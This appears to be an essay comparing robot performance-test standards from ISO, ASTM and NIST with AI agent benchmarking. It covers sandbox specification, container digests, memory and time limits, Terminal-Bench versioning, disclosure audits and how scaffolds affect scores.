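Weng and colleagues ran an adapted ISO procedure three times each on an industrial arm and a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 mm each time, with hardly any variation. The humanoid's average changed noticeably between runs, even with 250 samples per run. A longer version with 700 samples, run 200 times, still gave inconsistent results. The G1 has to balance while it reaches, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's limitations may explain part of the variation. Still, a procedure that works for a bolted-down arm can't be used unchanged on a humanoid.

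Part of the remedy is to use a coarser scale. One tester sets a reference, and later testers round their estimates to the same fixed steps, so small random differences usually disappear. In 200 repeats on the humanoid, each using about 600 samples, 196 gave the same result. The method guarantees with at least 95% probability that the reported value is within 0.195 mm of the true average. That margin would be too wide for the industrial arm, whose total displacement was less than a tenth as large.

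Agents also vary from run to run, so they are more like the humanoid than the arm. Two laboratories could get matching results more often by rounding success rates to the nearest ten percentage points, but rounding would hide smaller differences between agents.

### One docking test, several documents

Conditions in a working warehouse are harder to control than those in a measuring room. Driverless vehicles may pass from sunlight into cold storage, cross a dusty floor and lose their wireless connection on the way. NIST's *Automated Guided Vehicles Ripe for Standardized Performance Tests* explains that safety standards for these vehicles already existed in 2014 but did not directly cover how well a vehicle did its job. That April, ASTM's board approved a new committee, F45, to write performance tests.

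The committee split the work into separate documents, which testers can combine.

| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| F3244 | Navigation in a defined area |
| F3499 | Docking |
| F3218 | Environmental conditions |
| F3243 | Communication impairments |
| F3327 | Vehicle configuration |
| F3381 | Stationary obstacles |

F3244 and F3499 are test methods, and the other four documents are practices for describing or creating test conditions. Because the practices are separate, the committee doesn't have to write new rules for recording light or temperature every time it adds a test. *ASTM Committee F45 Driverless Automatic Guided Industrial Vehicles* (Norton and Bostelman, 2020) lists a guide to combining the documents as one of the committee's works in progress.

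#### A forklift at a rack

A buyer can use ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Confirming the Docking Performance of A-UGVs* (2021) to check whether a driverless forklift stops accurately in front of a rack. The term A-UGV covers automatic, automated and autonomous unmanned ground vehicles. A technician marks two goal points on the floor and puts two matching marks on the forklift. The forklift drives to the dock by any route, and the technician measures how far each mark is from its goal point.

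The buyer chooses the largest acceptable error. In one of ASTM's examples, this is 50 mm forwards or backwards and 40 mm to either side. The buyer can also limit the forklift's angle, the height of its forks and the time it takes to dock. A repetition succeeds if every measurement is within its limit, so the docking test turns continuous measurements into passes and failures. The forklift must succeed in at least 29 repetitions in a row.

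ASTM calls the limits "repeatability margins", but they apply to the distance from the goal. A forklift that always stopped 60 mm to the left of the goal would fail every time, even though it would be highly repeatable in ISO's sense.

A vehicle's tilt can add error to the measurement. If the marks are a metre above the measuring grid, a one-degree tilt shifts the reading by 17 mm, nearly half of the 40 mm sideways margin. ASTM therefore recommends placing the marks as close to the grid as possible.

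So far the test has needed only F3499. The technician now records the environment on the F3218 form and the vehicle's configuration using F3327. If the buyer also wants to know how well the forklift handles the approach to the dock, they can use F3244, in which the vehicle must drive down a straight aisle or through a junction of chosen width without touching or crossing the boundaries. The buyer can put a pallet in the aisle and use F3381 to describe it, or use F3243 to interrupt the vehicle's communications.

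In ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021), the buyer decides in advance what counts as success. If an obstacle blocks the whole aisle, success might mean that the vehicle stops and requests help. Agent evaluators could do the same for tasks that become impossible partway through. To pass, an agent would have to report a missing file instead of inventing its contents.

ASTM also requires testers to record whatever the vehicle relies on to find the dock. This includes reflectors or floor codes installed for the purpose, as well as ordinary features of the building. If a vehicle navigates by the ceiling lights, the technician records their type and location. Otherwise another site could copy the dock exactly but use different lights and get a different result.

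#### Recording what nobody can hold still

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions for Utilization with A-UGV Test Methods* (2019) groups conditions under eight headings: lighting, emissions from other sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, the floor or ground, and boundaries. It divides many of these into broad levels. Lighting, for example, has five, from darkness at no more than 1 lux to full sunlight at 10,000 lux or more. An office falls in the middle level, which runs from 100 to 1,000 lux.

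ASTM's broad levels make the form quick to fill in, but they can hide important differences in test conditions. The ISO standard requires room temperature to stay within a 4 °C range, while ASTM's level for offices and many warehouses spans 10 °C, from 16 to 26 °C. The ASTM practice refers testers who need greater precision to more detailed standards.

The tester also records on the form whether conditions vary. ASTM calls an environment static if it stays similar throughout the test, dynamic if it changes over time and transitional if conditions differ between parts of the test area. A warehouse that warms up between the morning and afternoon repetitions is dynamic. A vehicle that drives from a freezer to a loading dock passes through a transitional environment. In either case, the tester fills in a separate form for each set of conditions.

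Testers can also create a disturbance and record it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Implementing Communications Impairments on A-UGV Systems* (2021) covers interrupted connections, lost data, reduced data rates and delays. Radio interference is difficult to reproduce, so ASTM prefers software that slows or blocks traffic on a wired part of the network. The person requesting the test specifies the type, place and amount of the impairment and what the vehicle should do. The tester first runs the task with a normal connection to confirm that the vehicle can do it, and separately checks that the impairment works. Without the second check, a vehicle might appear robust only because the software failed to impair the connection.

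This practice would transfer easily to agent tests. An evaluator could delay a tool's replies by 15 seconds, starting with the tenth call, and record both the delay and the call where it began. If an agent makes 40 delayed calls one after another, the delays add ten minutes, or half of a 20-minute limit.

Vehicle configuration is harder to record on a form. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Recording the A-UGV Test Configuration* (2023) warns that vehicles have different capabilities and settings. Over repeated runs, a vehicle that redraws its map as it drives may behave differently from one with a fixed map. For an AI agent that keeps notes between attempts, the tenth attempt at a repair may likewise be easier than the first.

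ASTM's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025) extends the earlier environmental form to robotic and automatic systems in general, including fixed arms, and adds stairs to the ground features. It keeps the same eight headings, which suggests that much of the form didn't depend on the type of machine.

### When the task goes wrong during the run

NIST has also built four task boards to test assembly robots. The boards hold standard off-the-shelf parts of different sizes. According to *Performance measures to benchmark the grasping, manipulation, and assembly of deformable objects*, robots insert pegs and mesh gears on the first board, fit belts and pulleys on the second, and handle cables and wires on the other two. Each task has a set procedure and scoring rule, so researchers in different labs can compare their results.

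A factory robot may also have to cope with a change halfway through a job. NIST started the Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC) in 2017 to test this ability, which it calls agility. Teams write software for a simulated robot that collects parts into kits. The organisers identified 39 challenges, had industry rate their importance and the simulator's developers rate how hard they would be to simulate, and chose six. Downs, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Assessing Industrial Robot agility through international competitions*, describe the 2020 versions:

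- A part has to go into the kit the other way up.
- The gripper drops a part in the wrong place.
- An urgent order arrives while the robot is working on another.
- A part turns out to be defective after the robot has placed it.
- All the sensors stop working for a while.
- People walk through the robot's work area.

A configuration file specifies these events for each run. It can trigger an event at a set time or when the work reaches a certain state. For example, an urgent order can arrive once the robot has placed three parts that the new order also needs. If the order always arrived after 60 seconds, a fast robot might have finished the first kit while a slow one had barely started, so the two would face different problems. An agent evaluator could similarly change a customer's request after the agent's third edit to a file instead of after five minutes.

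ARIAC's score is less suitable as a standard measure because it depends partly on how fast the other teams are. For each order, a team earns up to four points per part, mostly for the right type, colour and position. Part of the score is multiplied by the average time of all the teams divided by the team's own time. If a team earns 20 points for an urgent order, which has a weight of three, and takes 80 seconds when the average is 100, this part of its score is 3 × (100 ÷ 80) × 20 = 75. If the average falls to 80 seconds the next year, the same performance earns 60. This is reasonable for choosing a winner, but someone comparing results across years would need the original times.

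The scoring rewarded cheap systems, and in 2017 one team exploited this by using a single sensor and guessing where the parts would be in their bins. The organisers changed the cost formula and added three human judges. In 2020 they also moved some shelves between runs so that teams couldn't script the robot's path in advance.

### A record for an agent run

Agent evaluators can control some conditions much better than a warehouse operator can. For instance, they can restore the same files before every attempt. But they may not control a live website or the model provider's computers. They could record the conditions they can't hold constant on a standard form, using the F45 documents as a guide to what to include.

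| Vehicle record | Possible agent record |
|---|---|
| Light, temperature, floor and other surroundings | Network speed, load on the host computer, response times of the model and tools |
| Static, dynamic or transitional environment | Saved copy of a website, live site that changes between attempts, or task that moves from local files to the live web |
| Vehicle configuration | Model, scaffold and tools, and whether the agent keeps notes between attempts |
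| Lights, walls and reflectors used to find the dock | Files, instructions and web pages the agent used |
| Type, timing and amount of a communication impairment | Type, timing and length of each planned tool failure, with the expected response |
| Date, place, people and required number of repetitions | The same |

Software could fill in much of this form. The scaffold can log the time of every call and the address of every page the agent opens, whereas a technician testing a vehicle has to measure the light and photograph the dock. Software can also save the pages themselves, which are more useful than their addresses if the site later changes.

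Some entries would have to be "unknown", because an outside tester usually can't see how a model provider groups requests or whether it has changed its servers. The baseline run in ASTM's communications practice suggests a partial solution. The tester could run the same small set of reference tasks before and after the main series. A large fall in the success rate would suggest that something had changed, even if the tester couldn't tell what. A small change could go unnoticed, and the extra runs cost money.

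A tester also can't tell from the form how much a recorded difference affected the results. If an agent solved fewer tasks at the laboratory with slower tools, the delay might explain the whole gap, or the agent might have had plenty of time anyway. To find out, the tester would have to change only the delay, as NIST does with light or water on the stairs.

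## What must be fixed in an agent's sandbox?

Before evaluators can hold an agent's environment constant, they have to list everything in it that might affect the results. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of what happens when they don't. Two agent systems both failed on 28 prompts, and the records didn't show whether the tasks were too hard or the agents had lacked something they needed.

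A full specification would cover at least these parts:

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Container image | The exact image, identified by its contents |
| Software versions | Every program and library, including any the agent downloads during the test |
| Files | The instructions, data and code the agent receives |
| Processors and memory | The amount reserved for each container |
| Enforcement | What happens when the agent exceeds that amount |
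| Time limit | Its length, and whether the agent knows it |
| Network access | Which outside addresses the agent can reach |
| Simulated services | The version and behaviour of any stand-in for a database, mail server or website |
| Starting state | How the evaluator restores it before each attempt |
| Verifier | The checking program and the files it inspects |

*SkillsBench* (2026), a collection of 87 agent tasks, specifies many of these. Each container starts from Ubuntu 24.04 and has one to four processor cores, 2 to 10 GB of memory, 10 GB of storage and no graphics processor. The software deletes the container after each attempt, so nothing carries over to the next. Another laboratory could reproduce most of this from the description. But Ubuntu's publisher updates the files behind the "Ubuntu 24.04" label from time to time, so two laboratories that use it may get different files.

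### What a container image copies

Docker, a widely used container program, builds an image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. The recipe might list steps such as starting from Ubuntu, installing Python and copying in a faulty program. Docker follows the recipe once, downloads what it needs and saves the resulting files as the image. Two laboratories that use the same image start with identical files. If each builds its own image from the recipe, a line that installs the latest version of a library may give them different versions.

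Rebuilding from recipes works poorly. Solarin (2026) tried it on 2,000 public code repositories in *It's Not Just Timestamps*. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those produced an identical one when rebuilt. Better build settings raised this to about 21%. Many of the remaining differences came from leftover logs and caches, which would rarely affect an agent, but others came from library versions that the recipe didn't fix. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) describes a looser standard that requires only the same components at the same versions, which would be enough for most agent tests.

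It is simpler to store the finished image and publish its digest, a long code computed from the contents. If anyone changes a single file, the digest changes. A tag such as "latest" doesn't guarantee the same image, because the publisher can attach it to a different one. Any laboratory can check a digest in seconds and know that every file matches, which is a clear advantage over plywood test apparatus.

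However, the image contains only files. It doesn't include the processor, memory or network, and a container normally shares the host computer's operating system kernel. The image also doesn't include anything the agent or the verifier fetches from the internet during the test.

Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, shows how much this matters. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025 with ready-made images to keep results reproducible, but by May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) had found nine tasks whose outside dependencies had changed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed the same revision in *Benchmarks as Software* and counted 12 affected tasks out of 89. The wooden staircases used in robot tests wear out, but they don't depend on websites that other companies can update.

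Such changes usually make a task harder or impossible, but they can also make it too easy. In one Terminal-Bench task, a broken build left the verifier without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted incorrect work. The average pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

Some laboratories repair benchmark tasks themselves. The developers of the Laguna language models ran so many attempts at once that they hit download limits on outside sites. According to their *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), they stored their own copies of the dependencies for seven Terminal-Bench tasks and updated versions in many others, which greatly reduced failures caused by the limits. But if every laboratory repairs the tasks in its own way, each ends up with a slightly different test. It would be better for the maintainers to make the repairs once and publish a new version.

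Maintainers can find many of these changes by regularly running a known-correct reference solution. If it stops passing, something in the environment has probably changed. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* adds a second check, that an agent that does nothing fails. Together these checks resemble the baseline run in ASTM's communications practice. They can still miss a change if the reference solution uses one library and an agent's equally good solution uses another, because the reference solution will still pass when the agent's library is missing.

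### How much memory should an agent have?

Two laboratories can use the same container image, specify the same memory limit and still run different tests. Anthropic discovered this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the limit. The software that runs containers reserves one amount of memory for a container and shuts the container down at a second amount, which can be equal or higher. Anthropic's system set both to the amount the task specified. If a task specified 4 GB, an agent that briefly needed 4.1 GB to install a program lost its container. The leaderboard used another provider, whose system tolerated brief excesses.

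To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives the error rates for three of them:

| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
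| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the specified amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score. Most of the agents that had crashed were not on their way to a correct solution, so they still failed with more resources.

Beyond that point, the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that avoided an infrastructure error had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the rise. The agent could now use approaches that a tighter limit had ruled out. For example, when a task requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a large set of Python packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory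 before the agent starts writing its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

A container that crashes during a brief memory spike is a failure of the test equipment, like the worn safety rope in the stairs test. An agent whose whole approach needs too much memory is more like a robot too wide for its lane. Both can produce the same out-of-memory error, so someone may have to read the record of the attempt to tell them apart.

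Anthropic recommends that each task state both the reserved amount and the shutdown limit. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specified amount met this condition, but other benchmarks would need their own measurements.

The size of the effect varies. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction on several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. When it gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the success rate rose by only 1.54 points, probably because those problems need less memory. Across the moderate settings on Terminal-Bench, scores differed by just under 2 points. Anthropic therefore advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the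 test configurations are documented and match.

Buchanan's team used a different rule to repair Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where a task's resource limits were too tight, they aimed to provide at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier had used. If these needed 2 GB, the task would get at least 3 GB. This guarantees room for one known solution, but an agent whose equally correct method needs 5 GB might still fail.

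Perhaps a benchmark could define both a tight and a generous memory setting and report a score for each, just as robot testers can choose among four apparatus widths. A company that plans to run agents on small, cheap machines would look at the score for the tight setting. Testing at both settings would roughly double the cost.

### Eight hours for every task

An agent spends part of its time limit waiting for the model's replies, so it gets less done when the provider's computers, which are outside the sandbox, are slow. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that the speed of the model's computers, the way containers shared machines, and the memory and time limits could each move the pass rate by 5 to 10 points.

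Buchanan and colleagues report that more than half of the failed attempts in tests of version 2.1 had run out of time. They then gave some agents up to 32 times the usual time limit. Under the usual limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one scaffold than with another, but extra time closed most of that gap. The slower scaffold could often do the work given more time. Users may well care about speed, but a pass rate alone doesn't show whether an agent was slow or unable to do the task.

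For Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method and ran the tasks with far more resources than they were likely to need. It then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, lists increases in processors and memory for many tasks as well, because some agents had failed only when their budget ran out.

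The leading models now rarely or never reach the time limit, though Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

This calibration differs slightly from Anthropic's recommendation. Anthropic looked for a limit that would prevent crashes but still pressure the agent to use resources sparingly, while the Terminal-Bench team mostly removed that pressure. As a result, the score should depend less on which laboratory has faster computers, but it also gives less credit to an agent that can work with few resources.

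Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reported nearly equal scores for GPT-5.6 Sol (34.4%) and Fable 5 (33.8%). On version 4.0, Fable 5 scored 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%, both ±3.8 points, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard. The new limits may have helped Fable 5 more, but the team had also removed eight of the 74 tasks and fixed 19 others, which could have contributed to the gap, as could chance.

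### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Version 4.0 added no new tasks. The team chose that number because it now uses version numbers to tell users what to do with old results. Most software developers would probably have expected 3.1.

| Number that rises | What changed | What to do with old results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | The agent's task or environment | Rerun the agent | A task gets more memory |
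| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The verifier | Regrade the saved work | The verifier starts accepting a correct answer it used to reject |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Something that should not affect scores | Reuse them | Someone corrects the documentation |

Each task has its own version, and the version of the whole collection reflects the largest change to any task. Suppose an agent has made five attempts at each of 66 tasks, 330 in all. If the maintainers give one task more memory and fix the verifier of another, the agent has to repeat its five attempts at the first task, and the software regrades the five at the second. The other 320 results stand, so the maintainers can repair tasks often without rerunning the whole collection each time.

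Regrading relies on keeping the agent and the verifier in separate containers, which Terminal-Bench has done since version 3.0. When an attempt ends, Harbor, the program that runs the benchmark, saves the agent's work and sends it to the verifier's container. To regrade the attempt later, Harbor copies the saved files into a fresh verifier container and runs the new checks without starting the agent. Harbor's *Regrade* explains that this works only if the saved files include everything the new verifier needs. If the old verifier examined a report and the new one also examines a database that was not saved, the agent has to do the task again.

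The savings could be large, because verifiers are a common source of error. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the instructions did not match the verifier in 16 of the 28 tasks that needed repair. On one programming task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers changed only the tests. A robot tester who found such a mistake in the judging rules would usually have to repeat the trial, unless someone had filmed it.

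The choice of repair also affects what the test measures. When a verifier checks for something the instructions don't mention, maintainers can add the requirement to the instructions or relax the verifier. The AI company Z.ai usually added the requirement in its own corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the official revision more often relaxed the verifier. Adding the requirement tells the agent part of the solution. It also changes what the agent sees, so under the new numbering it would require a rerun, while relaxing the verifier would require only a regrade.

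Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it couldn't view images directly. The note suited one setup, much as a shallower step might suit one robot. The official revision left such notes out so that every agent would face the same task.

Terminal-Bench counts pinning the version of a changing dependency as a change that leaves old results valid. This is true if the old results came from the version the maintainers pin. If the dependency had already changed while agents were being tested, the leaderboard would mix results from two environments under one version number.

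Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 evaluation tasks, has a simpler scheme. Each task's version has a number that rises whenever a change might make results incomparable, and a letter that changes when the commands for running the task change. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, a new prompt and a new scoring rule both raise the number. Readers can tell from the number that they shouldn't compare the scores, but not whether they could regrade the old runs or must repeat them.

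Either scheme helps only if people report the version with the score. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, repairing 28 tasks raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 12.1 points but GPT-5.4's by only 1.3, with each model using its own company's scaffold. GPT-5.4's lead shrank from 18 points to about 7. Comparing one model's old score with the other's new one would give a gap that matches neither version. The risk of such a mix-up is much greater for agents, because Terminal-Bench published three new versions between May and August 2026, while ASTM's stairs test has been in force since 2011.

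### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

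They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks made of fixed questions or short programming problems. They looked for five kinds of information: the benchmark's version and grader, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They scored each as absent (0), partially disclosed (0.5) or disclosed (1), then averaged the scores for the items that applied to each paper.

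The agent papers scored 0.38 on average and the older ones 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, partly because it counted failures by type. SWE-bench and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, scored lowest, at 0.20 each. None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by a digest, and none reported what it cost to run the models.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the environment category, which didn't apply to the older benchmarks, lowered the agent papers' average. But without that category, their scores for the agent papers still average 0.36, so the gap remains. They found missing information but no false statements, and a careful experiment can still be poorly described.

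The audit is small, and one person scored it in a single pass. Some decisions were close, such as giving the SWE-bench paper 0 for its scaffold and environment because its models received a prompt but no tools. If the auditor had marked this category as not applicable, the paper's score would have been 0.25. The audit also covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, several of which are years old, so it doesn't show how well companies describe their current results.

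When evaluators disclose a problem, readers can often allow for it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, a reader who knew that 23 problems were missing could calculate that its score on the full set would have been between 66.8% and 71.4%.

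Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the scaffold write a standard record at the end of every run, listing the image digest, the step limit, the cost and the other items they looked for. This would take little effort once set up. However, their items don't include the memory limit or how the system enforces it, so a paper could get full marks and still omit the setting that moved Anthropic's score by 6 points. The record should therefore include both the reserved memory and the limit that triggers a shutdown.

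## Which system does the score belong to?

A complete record of the sandbox does not describe the agent. Robot testers have a similar problem, because a robot with a new arm or a bigger battery is in effect a different machine. NIST therefore attaches each result to a configuration instead of a product name.

### A name, a weight and a photograph

Each configuration gets a make, a model and a unique name that identifies its battery, radio, sensors, payload and arm. NIST has testers weigh the robot and photograph it against a backdrop marked in 20 cm squares, with close-ups of the components and the operator's controls. They also photograph the tools and the loaded shipping cases. If the team needs another tool during the week, the testers add it to the photograph. With these records, another site can rebuild the configuration and a buyer can order it.

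NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* requires developers to "freeze" that configuration and put it through every applicable test in the suite. Suppose a developer adds an arm that lets a robot open doors but makes it tip over on stairs. If the developer could remove the arm for the stairs test and refit it for the door test, the results would describe a robot that can do both, even though neither configuration can.

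For the same reason, testers repeat the whole suite for any variation. This takes less than a week, since most of the 20 to 30 tests take under an hour each. If a robot has improvements to a configuration that NIST has already tested, testers repeat only a sample from each group of tests, such as endurance, radio range and crossing ramps. NIST's guide doesn't say how to tell an improvement from a new configuration.

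### What belongs in an agent's configuration

An agent's configuration includes at least the model, scaffold, prompt, token budget and reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts). One Snorkel AI coding leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra twice. It solved 16.3% of 196 checkpoints at very high effort, at a cost of $3.87 per checkpoint, and 14.8% (three fewer checkpoints) at medium effort, at a cost of $1.33 per checkpoint. The two entries also list different versions of Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, so effort may not explain the whole gap.

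Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the configuration systematically. Their agents could use published specialist models for four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The team varied five things:

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | 4, from the bare task to a full recipe |
| Reasoning | 3, from none to reasoning that stays in view for later steps |
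| Instructions to check the answer | 4, from none to a ban on submitting without convincing checks |
| Time limit | 3: 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
| Model | 3 sizes from one family |

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. With five runs of each, there were 2,160 runs per task and 8,640 in the main experiment.

On three of the tasks, the specialist was better than the agent's own model. The team measured how much of that gap the agent closed:

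G = (S − B) / (R − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the score of its model working alone and R is the specialist's score. On the RNA task, B was 0 and R was 0.735, so an agent that scored 0.588 would have closed 80% of the gap.

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks, ahead of model size and time. This ranking partly depends on the levels the team chose, since the difference between no help and a full recipe is very large. When the team repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from rerunning the same configuration, so a single run is weak evidence about any of these settings.

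The prompt is therefore part of the tested system. In the stair test, a repetition counts as a failure if someone gives the operator a tip about how the robot is doing. Someone evaluating AI agents has to decide in advance which tips are part of the task and give every agent the same ones.

In the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, access to the specialist lowered the agents' scores. The model alone answered about 97% of the questions correctly and the specialist answered 67%, but the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Like the arm, which was a handicap on the stairs, the specialist was useful for other jobs but not for this one.

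A written record can also be wrong. Weighing a robot might reveal a battery that nobody mentioned, but evaluators often can't inspect a model they reach through another company's service. Epoch AI tested an open model from OpenAI at three levels of reasoning effort and found that it performed the same at all three through one provider, because the setting wasn't being passed on correctly. A record of those tests would have listed three configurations when only one was tested.

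### The expert at the controls

A robot's result also depends on who drives it. NIST lets the developer choose an expert operator, reasoning that the developer wants the best possible result. The score describes the robot and operator together at their best, and developers should not promise customers better performance than that. The expert's score also serves as the 100% mark for training other operators. If the expert completes two repetitions a minute and a bomb technician completes 1.2 with the same robot, the technician scores 60%.

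Operators may watch the robot while they practise. During the test they control it from where they cannot see or hear it, as they would in a real emergency. If the robot does some of the work autonomously, the tester also records the percentage of time the operator spends interacting with it.

The nearest counterpart to a robot's driver is the team that builds an agent's scaffold and writes its prompt, so testing a model in its developer's own product, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a reasonable equivalent of testing a robot with an expert operator. NIST's reasoning works for a coding test, where the developer wants a high score, but less well for a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, where the developer may be happy with a low score. In that case, an independent tester would have good reason to try other scaffolds too.

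### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

If every developer uses its own scaffold, readers see what each system can do but can't tell how much of a system's lead comes from its model. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find the limits of current ability.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) aims to make fairer comparisons on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Only two of these had previously been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models the team was interested in. The leaderboard, HAL, uses one program to run the agents, log every call to a model and add up the cost. The team tested nine models in 21,730 attempts for about $40,000.

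More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Scaffolds also greatly affected cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 to run, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577 and scored two points lower.

HAL mostly uses a different scaffold for each benchmark, suited to its tasks. Every model gets the same scaffold within a benchmark, but changing it between benchmarks breaks NIST's rule of freezing the configuration across tests, much like giving every robot the same arm for the door test and the same tracks for the stairs test. The HAL team also built a generalist scaffold, which is closer to NIST's approach, and ran it on three benchmarks. The specialised scaffold beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another, although the generalist was usually cheaper. A buyer who wants one agent for many jobs might learn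 more from the generalist's lower scores.

HAL's design assumed that a scaffold which suited one model would suit the others reasonably well. That assumption failed on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers. The post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and HAL's *Claude Code* page give these scores for four Anthropic models:

| Model | HAL's scaffold, CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
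|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Opus 4.1 comes first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. The HAL team doesn't know why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may get in the way of stronger models. The team corrected grading errors by hand, which raised Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code to 95%. That score isn't comparable to the 42% from CORE-Agent, which came from the old grading.

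HAL has since stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability, according to Princeton University's *HAL* page.

Claude Code did not have the same advantage elsewhere. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, which were not tuned for any particular model family. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. METR resampled its results to see how stable the comparison was. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

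METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. A scaffold that counts as expert for everyday work may therefore not count as expert for an unattended test.

#### How much difference does a scaffold make?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with a common scaffold, while switching Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. They limit the claim to models of similar ability, which makes the differences between models small from the start, but buyers choosing among the leading models are also comparing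 models of similar ability.

Most of this evidence lacks a control. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models with three scaffolds, then reran many of the combinations. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating the run with nothing changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result on 15 customer-service tasks, where changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to four tasks and an identical rerun moved another's by two.

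No scaffold was consistently best in Liu and Han's tests, but some did much better or worse with particular models. OpenCode, an open coding scaffold, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. In the first case, the model's replies were cut off at a length limit and OpenCode didn't continue them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the scaffold had little overall effect, explaining 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But one of its three models lost 5.8 to 7.5 points with one scaffold.

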